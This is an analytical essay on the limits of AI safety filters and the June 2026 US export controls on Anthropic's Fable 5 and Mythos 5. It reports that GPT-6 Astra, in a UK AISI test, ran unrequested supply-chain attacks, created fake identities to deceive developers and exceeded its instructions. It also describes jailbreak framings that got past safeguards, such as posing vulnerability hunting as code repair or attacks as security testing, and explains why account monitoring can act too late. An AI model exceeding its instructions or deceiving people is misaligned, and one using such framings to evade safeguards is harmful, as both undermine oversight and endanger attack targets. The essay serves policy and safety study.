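The last assumption is the least realistic. Ball and colleagues construct a model that behaves this way, and they acknowledge that its behavior may be contrived. This shows that no fast, external filter can protect every possible model, but not that Claude or ChatGPT has this weakness. They add that weaknesses that looked artificial have later caused real losses, such as the more than $60 million stolen in a 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. This is a good reason not to guarantee that an external filter will always work, but it does not show how likely the filter is to fail.

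Ball and colleagues' proof does not cover every filter. The first stage of Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, for example, works on the model's internal computations, so it might detect a hidden request once the model has decoded it. Nobody has proved that such detectors are reliable.

### From a possible bypass to an affordable one

A proof that a bypass exists does not show that anyone could find it with a practical amount of effort. A thief trying one code per second could need almost 32,000 years to open a lock with a twelve-digit code. A flaw in the lock might shorten the search to minutes, but the thief cannot tell whether there is such a flaw just from knowing that a code exists.

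Amer and colleagues make a similar distinction in their more general proof. Suppose a rule forbids a model to write any program that would delete a user's files. A program might delete them only after a long calculation ends, and no method can determine for every such program whether the calculation will end. If the model can produce any text of any length, every filter for this rule will misjudge infinitely many outputs. Those outputs could still be extremely rare in ordinary use, and the proof sets no minimum for the filter's average error rate. The proof also does not cover real models, because their outputs have limited length.

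The same paper shows that exact enforcement is sometimes possible while a program is running. A monitor that observes every action the program takes, and can stop each one, can perfectly enforce a ban on a fixed list of actions. It may therefore be easier to stop an AI agent from deleting files than to judge beforehand whether its code would do so. Such a monitor cannot prevent harm from information that a person reads and uses elsewhere.

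*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) reports experiments in which giving filters a larger query budget reduced the rate of harmful outputs at first, but the rate then leveled off above zero for every model and type of filter tested. Raising the query budget of these filters would eventually bring little benefit, although a different design might do better.

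The cost of bypassing a filter can be measured, and FAR.AI's estimates ranged from $58 for one model to more than $14,000 for others. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes comparing the effort a bypass takes with what attackers are willing to spend, then estimating the remaining risk. A filter that costs $14,000 to bypass might deter most vandals, but an intelligence agency could easily afford it.

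### Narrow, expensive and quickly noticed

Anthropic responds to these arguments with defense in depth. thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* quotes a June 12, 2026 statement in which the company predicts that someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. The company plans to keep bypasses narrow or expensive and to notice them quickly, so the plan's success depends on how much harm an attacker can do before the company notices.

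Monitoring is most useful against attacks that need the model's help over a long period. An intruder who relies on a model to move through a company's network for several days loses that help when the developer closes the account.

Monitoring is much less useful when one answer gives the user everything they need, because closing an account does not erase what they have copied. Even a filter that reacts during an answer can be too late, because many services display text while the model is still writing it. Sun and colleagues note that a later block cannot recall the part already shown. The developer could hold back the whole answer until a filter has checked it, but then every user would wait longer.

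The time between getting an answer and causing harm also matters. An attacker with a working exploit for an unpatched flaw might use it within minutes. If the AI developer discovers the bypass that evening, it can use the stored conversation to warn the software's maker, but some victims may already have lost their data.

A person who obtained instructions for a biological weapon would still need materials and a good deal of laboratory work. That might leave time to prevent the attack, but only if the developer could identify the user and alert the police, since banning the account would achieve almost nothing.

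When a single answer can lead to harm, the developer has to rely mainly on preventing that answer or making the filter take too much time or money to bypass. Even a bypass that works on few requests is dangerous if it unlocks the one answer the attacker needs. A high false-alarm rate is easiest to justify for this kind of harm. Blocking 1,000 harmless requests to stop one malicious request may be reasonable if that request could lead to mass casualties, but not if it would produce a scan that any free tool can run.

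### How far software security is a guide

Anthropic compares jailbreaks to software flaws because no program is immune to flaws. Software companies expect researchers to find them. The companies grade each flaw's severity and release a patch, usually without withdrawing the product in the meantime.

Anthropic has adopted much of this system. It has drafted a severity scale and invited researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. It is also creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Glukhov and colleagues had recommended a similar change in 2023. They argued that developers should treat filtering as a security problem and manage it with tools such as access controls and user monitoring, rather than expect better machine learning to solve it.

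The comparison between jailbreaks and software flaws is weakest on patching. Anthropic acknowledges that software flaws are generally easier to find and fix. A programmer can often trace a flaw to particular lines of code and correct them. A jailbreak exploits behavior that a model or classifier has learned from examples, so there may be no particular line to correct. The developer can retrain the classifier, but then has to test whether variations of the jailbreak still work and whether the new version blocks more harmless requests.

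The developer of a closed model can update its filter for every user at once, whereas a software company may have to wait months for a customer such as a hospital to install a patch. Developers of open-weight models don't have this advantage.

The two cases also differ in who can protect themselves. The owner of a flawed program can install the patch or switch the program off, but the victims of an attack planned with a jailbroken model may never have used the model and cannot repair its filter.

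Not all software is released first and patched later. Aviation regulators require evidence that an aircraft's control software is safe before the aircraft carries passengers, because a patch cannot undo a crash. A model that helps with both routine debugging and dangerous biology may need the looser standard for debugging and the stricter one for biology.

A standard can be strict without requiring that a filter never fail. Amer and colleagues recommend that rules state a tolerable error rate for a specified pattern of use and a specified kind of attacker. For example, a regulator could require that a skilled team with $100,000 and a month of access fail to find a universal jailbreak. A developer could pass or fail that test, but no amount of testing could show that a useful filter has no bypass.

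## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models, which it lifted on June 30. While the controls were in place, officials, Anthropic and outside experts argued about how serious one bypass was and whether it justified the order. As Anthropic later pointed out, governments had no agreed standard for deciding when a jailbreak was serious enough to act on.

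### Earlier disputes

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already fighting over military use of the company's models. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use them for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that when the talks failed, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the models and labeled the company a "supply chain risk". The label also barred defense contractors from using the models on Pentagon work. Anthropic is challenging the label in a lawsuit that does not concern the June order.

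The two sides had also disagreed about who could use Mythos. In April, Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model to 12 launch partners and then to about 40 more US software companies. The administration later approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organizations, many of them overseas. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked.

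Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration first threatened export controls over this episode, a couple of weeks before imposing them. The Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Some officials therefore wanted to restrict Anthropic's models before Amazon's researchers had bypassed any safety filters.

A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon fight had nothing to do with the order. But Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls as further proof that he had been right to drop Anthropic. Hegseth's reaction made it harder to dismiss the suspicion that Commerce acted to punish the company, though it is not evidence that Commerce did so.

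### What the Amazon researchers found

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and also sells access to its models. Soon after Fable 5's release, Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. In its first statement, on June 12, Anthropic had mentioned only the vulnerabilities.

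Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) describes her finding that Fable 5 refused when the researchers openly asked it to look for security problems in code with known vulnerabilities, but cooperated when they presented the work as ordinary repair. The researchers then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris acknowledged that an attacker might use the same process to find flaws, but she did not consider it a bypass, because defenders need this kind of help every day.

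Officials described something much more dangerous than Anthropic did. Sources told Axios that the researchers had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, summarizes press reports that the method gave access to abilities such as finding previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the demonstration it reviewed revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

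Anthropic and Moussouris give the more detailed account, but Anthropic had an interest in making the bypass look minor, and it had chosen Moussouris as the reviewer. Even if they are right about the flaws, a test on code with known flaws does not show whether the same method would find unknown ones.

### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the material in Amazon's report and found that many less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company said in its June 12 statement that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass.

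The exploit code was apparently even easier to produce. Anthropic says all eight models it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

Anthropic is the only source for these results. Its post lists the models but does not give the number of flaws or how many attempts each model needed. Amazon helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence, but that does not mean Amazon endorsed the comparison.

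The comparison also covers only the code in the report. Two models that do equally well on simple flaws can differ greatly on hard ones. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 built working exploits about ten times as often as Opus 4.8. A more informative experiment would have used Amazon's method on code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. If Fable 5 had still found them, the officials would have had a much stronger case.

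Anthropic says the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos. That finding is important if the company tried the technique on harder targets, but much weaker if it only repeated the tasks in the report.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass during a call he had scheduled with White House officials for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that he was also worried about the cyber abilities of other companies' leading models.

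Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain.

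During the talks, Anthropic's representatives argued that the bypass was simple and that other models could produce the same results, but they did not persuade the officials. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

Officials later gave differing accounts of why they acted. Sacks wrote that the administration had learned of the jailbreak and asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

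Both accounts could be true if the call prompted the evaluation or added to one already under way. But only about a day passed between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter, which left little time to study a new bypass. Kessler said the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the order, and that this kind of letter did not require such a review. When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessing models was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department.

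### Why a rule about foreign nationals shut out everyone

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a specific company that it needs a license for certain exports. These letters take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new regulation. BIS had earlier used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick's letter said Anthropic needed a license before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement would last until further notice, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

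The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. If a chip designer in Texas shows controlled blueprints to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. Lutnick's letter treated access to Fable 5 the same way. The rule does not apply to U.S. citizens or lawful permanent residents.

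Anthropic therefore had to know the nationality of everyone who used the models. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because an address shows at best where a person is. Such a block would have cut off an American visiting Paris and let in a French student in Boston. Business customers made the problem harder, since one company's software might send requests for employees from a dozen countries.

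The alternative, according to the law firm Steptoe, was for Anthropic to get licenses covering all the foreign nationals who used the models. The order was already in force, so any foreign user who gained access in the meantime could have exposed the company to penalties. Anthropic suspended both models for every customer.

The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that excluding them could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Citizens of allied countries were covered too. Anthropic was already blocking access by foreign adversaries, according to Axios, so much of the order's additional effect fell on people in friendly countries and in the United States.

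### Whether Commerce had the authority

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the first comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence agencies in certain countries will get hold of an item.

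Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the stated concern as use of the models by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick named this danger but, according to Bloomberg, gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary.

The regulation on military intelligence also covers far fewer countries than the order did. According to Mayer Brown, there is no precedent for using these grounds to impose a worldwide license requirement on every foreign person, whatever their purpose. But the firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing that foreign intelligence services would use the models.

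The most disputed legal question was whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code.

Past practice also counts against the government. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that letting people use software remotely is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

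Commerce might reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, in which a developer trains another model on a huge number of the first model's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this with Claude. However, the deemed-export rule does not cover software in the form that computers run, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review argues that, by the same logic, the possibility of distillation should not make using a model a deemed export.

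Rozenshtein suggested a different legal theory, under which some of a model's answers might count as technology. Export law defines technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks. A ban on all foreign access would then make sense only if the filters could not reliably block those answers, so the government would have to show that Fable 5's filters were inadequate, which the two sides disputed.

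Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible, but he was writing on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter controlled the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He also questioned whether it would survive a First Amendment challenge, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

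No court settled these questions in the case that Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, brought on June 23. The company argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

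In a letter dated June 18, four members of the House also asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether other public models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the order.

### The officials' complaints

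Several officials were angrier about Anthropic's conduct than about the bypass. One told Axios that the company knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. "They came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork," the official said. Another complaint was that Anthropic had not honored the executive order on AI and cybersecurity that the president had issued a week before the release.

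The timing makes this second complaint hard to assess. The executive order called for voluntary cooperation, and The Decoder notes that the government had not yet set up the clearinghouse that could have approved the release. Anthropic says it received explicit approval to release Fable 5. In Axios' earlier report, a source close to the company said only that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side, and they differ on whether officials explicitly approved the release or only did not object to it.

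Officials also thought Anthropic had dismissed their concerns. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Sacks said Amodei had refused to do either, according to Fortune, but a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic may have offered to look into the bypass but declined to take the model offline in the meantime, and officials may have regarded this as a refusal.

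The government had some support outside the administration. Steptoe reports that Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said he agreed with the government and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning".

An official told Axios that the government left other companies' models unrestricted because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This answers the charge of unequal treatment if the danger lies in what a model could do without its filters. Anthropic instead judged the danger by what this particular bypass had unlocked. By that measure, GPT-5.5 was no safer, since it could find the same flaws without a bypass.

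### What the White House wanted fixed

Herrera and Nolan report that, according to press accounts, officials were insisting on guardrails for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. Sacks had described a much narrower demand, which concerned one known jailbreak.

A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested another possibility to Axios, that a change of attitude at Anthropic might be enough if perfect resistance was impossible. These accounts may reflect different officials' views, or a position that changed during the talks. They left Anthropic without a clear public target, and the four House members asked Commerce what criteria it would use to lift the order.

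The strictest version of the requirement, that nobody ever bypass the filters, would have been very hard to meet. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes an earlier Anthropic defense that the company opened to public attack. It held for five days before participants broke it completely, including with a universal jailbreak, after sending more than 300,000 messages and spending about 3,700 hours. Fable 5's filters are newer and may be much stronger, but Anthropic would still have had no way to show that nobody could ever bypass them.

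### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. In its June 12 statement, the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers.

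Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. A confidential letter to one company, with no public evidence, did not meet that description.

The Decoder found it somewhat ironic that Anthropic, after months of warning how dangerous Mythos-class models were, had to argue that existing models could do similar things. The two claims are compatible, because the warnings were about the model without filters and the defense was about what one bypass had extracted from the filtered version. Still, officials who had taken the warnings seriously had reason to worry about any hole in the filters, and they could not know how much it let through without testing it.

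### The security experts' letter

On June 14, cybersecurity leaders published an open letter asking Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organized the letter. More than 100 experts and executives eventually signed, including Moussouris and people from Nvidia, Adobe, Google and Sophos.

The letter's signatories mainly argued that Mythos-class models are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, SC Media reports. They said the bypass had only enabled secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive ability. They also said that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do similar code reviews.

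Their other argument was that the order hurt defenders, who could no longer use the best models, while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. According to Kahn, the letter also said that Fable 5's protections were so aggressive that security professionals had joked about them on launch day.

Because the signatories work for many companies, including competitors of Anthropic, their opposition is harder to dismiss as self-interest. But many of them defend software for a living and wanted the tool back. Their experience helps them judge whether code review is routine, but judging what else the bypass might have unlocked would have required access to Fable 5 and the Amazon report.

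The claim that Mythos is not uniquely good fits poorly with Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, but it fits the Amazon findings much better. The letter also said that AI had been generating working exploits "at superhuman levels since last year". That is a reason not to single out Fable 5, but an official could equally take it as a reason to restrict more models.

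Danny Jenkins, who runs the cybersecurity company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine". He thinks the government should focus on making computer systems more secure, because attackers will find the flaws with or without a particular model.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. By the next day the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan, but Politico reported on June 18 that the two sides were working on a deal. Lutnick then relaxed the controls in two steps.

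| Date of Lutnick's letter | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | License needed for any foreign national | License needed for any foreign national |
| June 26 | No change | No license needed for listed trusted partners, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign employees |
| June 30 | No license needed | No license needed |

In the June 26 letter, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce had evaluated the risk of diversion and that an annex listed the approved organizations. Anthropic said these were US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the license requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s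 Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

Mythos 5 therefore came back before Fable 5, the model with the reported bypass, even though Mythos 5 had fewer filters. This makes sense if the government's main worry was who would use the models. Commerce could check a list of infrastructure operators one by one, but not the general public, so Fable 5 depended much more on its filters.

The June 30 letter removed the license requirement for both models. In *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Baran (2026) reports that Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious activity involving the models, and to work with the government on how Anthropic releases current and future models. Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

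After the license requirement ended, Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, but Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic worked with the government on the retrained classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company says that in a very small share of cases, the model may still give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. These are Anthropic's own measurements and cover only that technique, so they do not show how well the classifier stops variations of it.

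Moussouris had predicted that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. The 99% figure is evidence against the first part, if blocking this one technique counts as a meaningful fix. The second part was at least partly right, because the new classifier causes more false alarms. Anthropic did not say how many more, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

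When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic argued that the bypass was harmless, saying that Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws. If so, the fix barely hinders an attacker looking for the kind of flaws in the Amazon report, while ordinary programmers face more false alarms. The fix is more useful if the technique would also have worked on harder targets, where Opus 4.8 is much weaker.

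Anthropic is also the source for the claim that CAISI considers both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Kessler did not confirm this in testimony.

If Anthropic has reported the view correctly, government testers thought highly of the same filters whose failure had led to the order. The order could still be consistent with that view, because a filter can be stronger than any other and still be too weak for the model it protects. The government also appears to have lifted the controls without requiring filters that nobody could bypass, since even Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks.

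The other changes concerned how Anthropic deals with the government. It promised to give officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside the government's testers. The company will also tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, share the safeguards it builds in response, and set aside computing power for government testing and research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft the severity scale for jailbreaks that it published in July.

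Anthropic described most of this as an expansion of nearly two years of work with the government, and it asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. Kessler testified in July that he expected the government to develop more rules for releasing such models. According to S&P Global, he also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the process in the June executive order.

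## The argument from bypassable safeguards to restricted access

By late 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, so the mere existence of a bypass doesn't explain why officials restricted Fable 5 and left its competitors online. No official published a complete argument in June, but the statements of officials and their supporters suggest one with six premises:

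1. Without its filters, the model could seriously harm national systems, such as government networks, banks or the power grid.
2. The public version has the same abilities, so only the filters keep the public from using them.
3. A capable adversary can afford to bypass the filters.
4. The bypass gives the adversary more than other available tools do.
5. The developer may not notice the misuse in time to stop it.
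6. Restricting who may use the model prevents more harm than it causes to defenders, customers and allies.

The first five describe a danger. The last compares the benefits of a restriction with its costs, so someone could accept that the danger is real and still oppose the order.

### What an unfiltered model could do

On June 11, 2026, the day before the order, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". Warner, a Democrat, is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. He attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

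An unnamed US official later gave the Associated Press a more modest account, published in SecurityWeek as *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had used Mythos in a testing exercise under Project Glasswing, and it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. The official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

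An attacker who finds a flaw still has to exploit it without being detected. The two accounts may be compatible, because the official did not rule out that the model exploited the flaws later. But Warner was repeating what Rudd had told him, and *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (The CyberSec Guru, 2026) pointed out that nobody had published a technical account of the method or the systems involved. Shashank Joshi, who reported Warner's remark in The Economist, wrote that it would be a mistake to read it literally. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* quotes him as saying that the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions.

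Some reports confused this exercise with the bypass that Amazon's researchers found. SC Media's *Senate testimony alleges AI model breached NSA systems in hours* attributed the break-ins to the jailbreak, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* linked the exercise to the sudden ban. But the agencies were working with Anthropic and didn't need to trick the model. Warner mentioned the exercise to argue for mandatory testing of new models before release. The exercise is evidence of what Mythos can do for authorized experts, but not of what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5.

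In September 2026, UK AISI published better-documented evidence about OpenAI's models. It had tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations with the cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people install. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

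Nobody had asked for these attacks, and the targets were outside the scope of the test. The 29.2% therefore measures how often the model exceeded its instructions, and an attacker who ordered such an attack might get a different success rate. UK AISI also cautions that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Restricting access by nationality would do little about this danger, which can arise when an honest user runs the model.

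A test that UK AISI reported in December bears more directly on what an attacker could achieve. The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in, and told the models to take control of the company's research systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

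The models had some advantages over a real attacker. A configuration error gave them more initial access than UK AISI intended, and no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a Windows security feature was switched off because it worked poorly with the simulation. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organization, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British business networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that the test network may have been more secure than many real ones.

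OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about Astra from its own tests. The model built a complete attack that started in a browser, escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This finding is unlikely to be advertising alone, because it obliged OpenAI to add safeguards.

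These results make the first premise convincing for the strongest models of late 2026. The public evidence was weaker in June, when it consisted mainly of Anthropic's own tests, UK AISI's results for an earlier Mythos model and Warner's secondhand account. The harm also depends on how well the target is protected. In IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), security advisers recommend that organizations isolate vulnerable systems and improve detection now, while planning longer-term upgrades to software that is hard to modernize.

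### Whether only the filters stand in the way

Anthropic says Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so nobody disputes that the public version has the dangerous abilities. OpenAI also relies on safeguards to limit what the public can do with Astra. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reports in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy results by saying the released model has stricter safeguards than the version UK AISI tested. Users who want wider access need an additional security review.

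It is harder to show that the filters are the only obstacle. Mathur reports that UK AISI lists several others, including developer monitoring, the difficulty of getting into a network, and security teams that may detect the attack. A jailbroken model may also lose some of its ability on long tasks, as Zhu and colleagues found in a preliminary experiment.

An official could reply that these obstacles are unreliable. Monitoring may act too late, and a small hospital may have no security team working overnight. OpenAI also relies mainly on its safeguards, which it says must robustly prevent malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or from carrying out entire attacks on hardened targets.

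Even so, a narrow bypass unlocks only a small part of what the filters block. An official who judged Amazon's bypass by what Mythos 5 could do without any filters would have overestimated what it unlocked.

### What an adversary can afford

An intelligence agency can pay a team of specialists for months, even if a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 costs far more than FAR.AI's lower limit of $14,000. Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of expert attack, which is a serious obstacle for a criminal working alone but a minor one for a state.

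Once the safeguards were bypassed, the cost of running the model would hardly matter. In the Zero Energy test, the median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security. Neither figure includes the cost of bypassing the safeguards, because UK AISI had disabled them.

Real attacks also provide evidence. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. Knutsson reports in *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine* that the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government bodies.

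The group got past the safeguards partly by presenting its attacks as legitimate security testing. Claude then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for major decisions. A few of the attacks succeeded. Claude made mistakes, such as inventing login details and treating public information as secret, so the attackers could not rely on its results without checking them.

This campaign shows that a state-sponsored group was willing and able to bypass a leading developer's safeguards, but not that it could have bypassed the much stricter safeguards on Fable 5, which came out about nine months after Anthropic detected the campaign. Still, Anthropic predicts that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The third premise is therefore well supported for states, but much less so for ordinary criminals facing the best-defended models.

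### Whether the bypass gives more than other tools

In June, Anthropic's main defense was that weaker models could find the same flaws. Officials issued warnings but never published a competing test, so the public had only Anthropic's measurements.

A bypass can also save an attacker time. GAO acknowledged that the details in the attack plans it obtained from four chatbots "were not novel" and that many were available online. But it found that AI produced in hours what could otherwise have taken weeks or months, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). The chatbots could also suggest ideas that basic research would not easily have turned up.

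The same distinction applies to cyberattacks. At the success rates in Anthropic's Firefox test, an attacker would need about 11 attempts per working exploit with Opus 4.8 and about one with Mythos 5, if every attempt had the same chance of success. But some flaws may be too hard for Opus 4.8 however often it tries. The objection that a weaker model can do the same thing is therefore a complete answer only if that model does it about as reliably and quickly.

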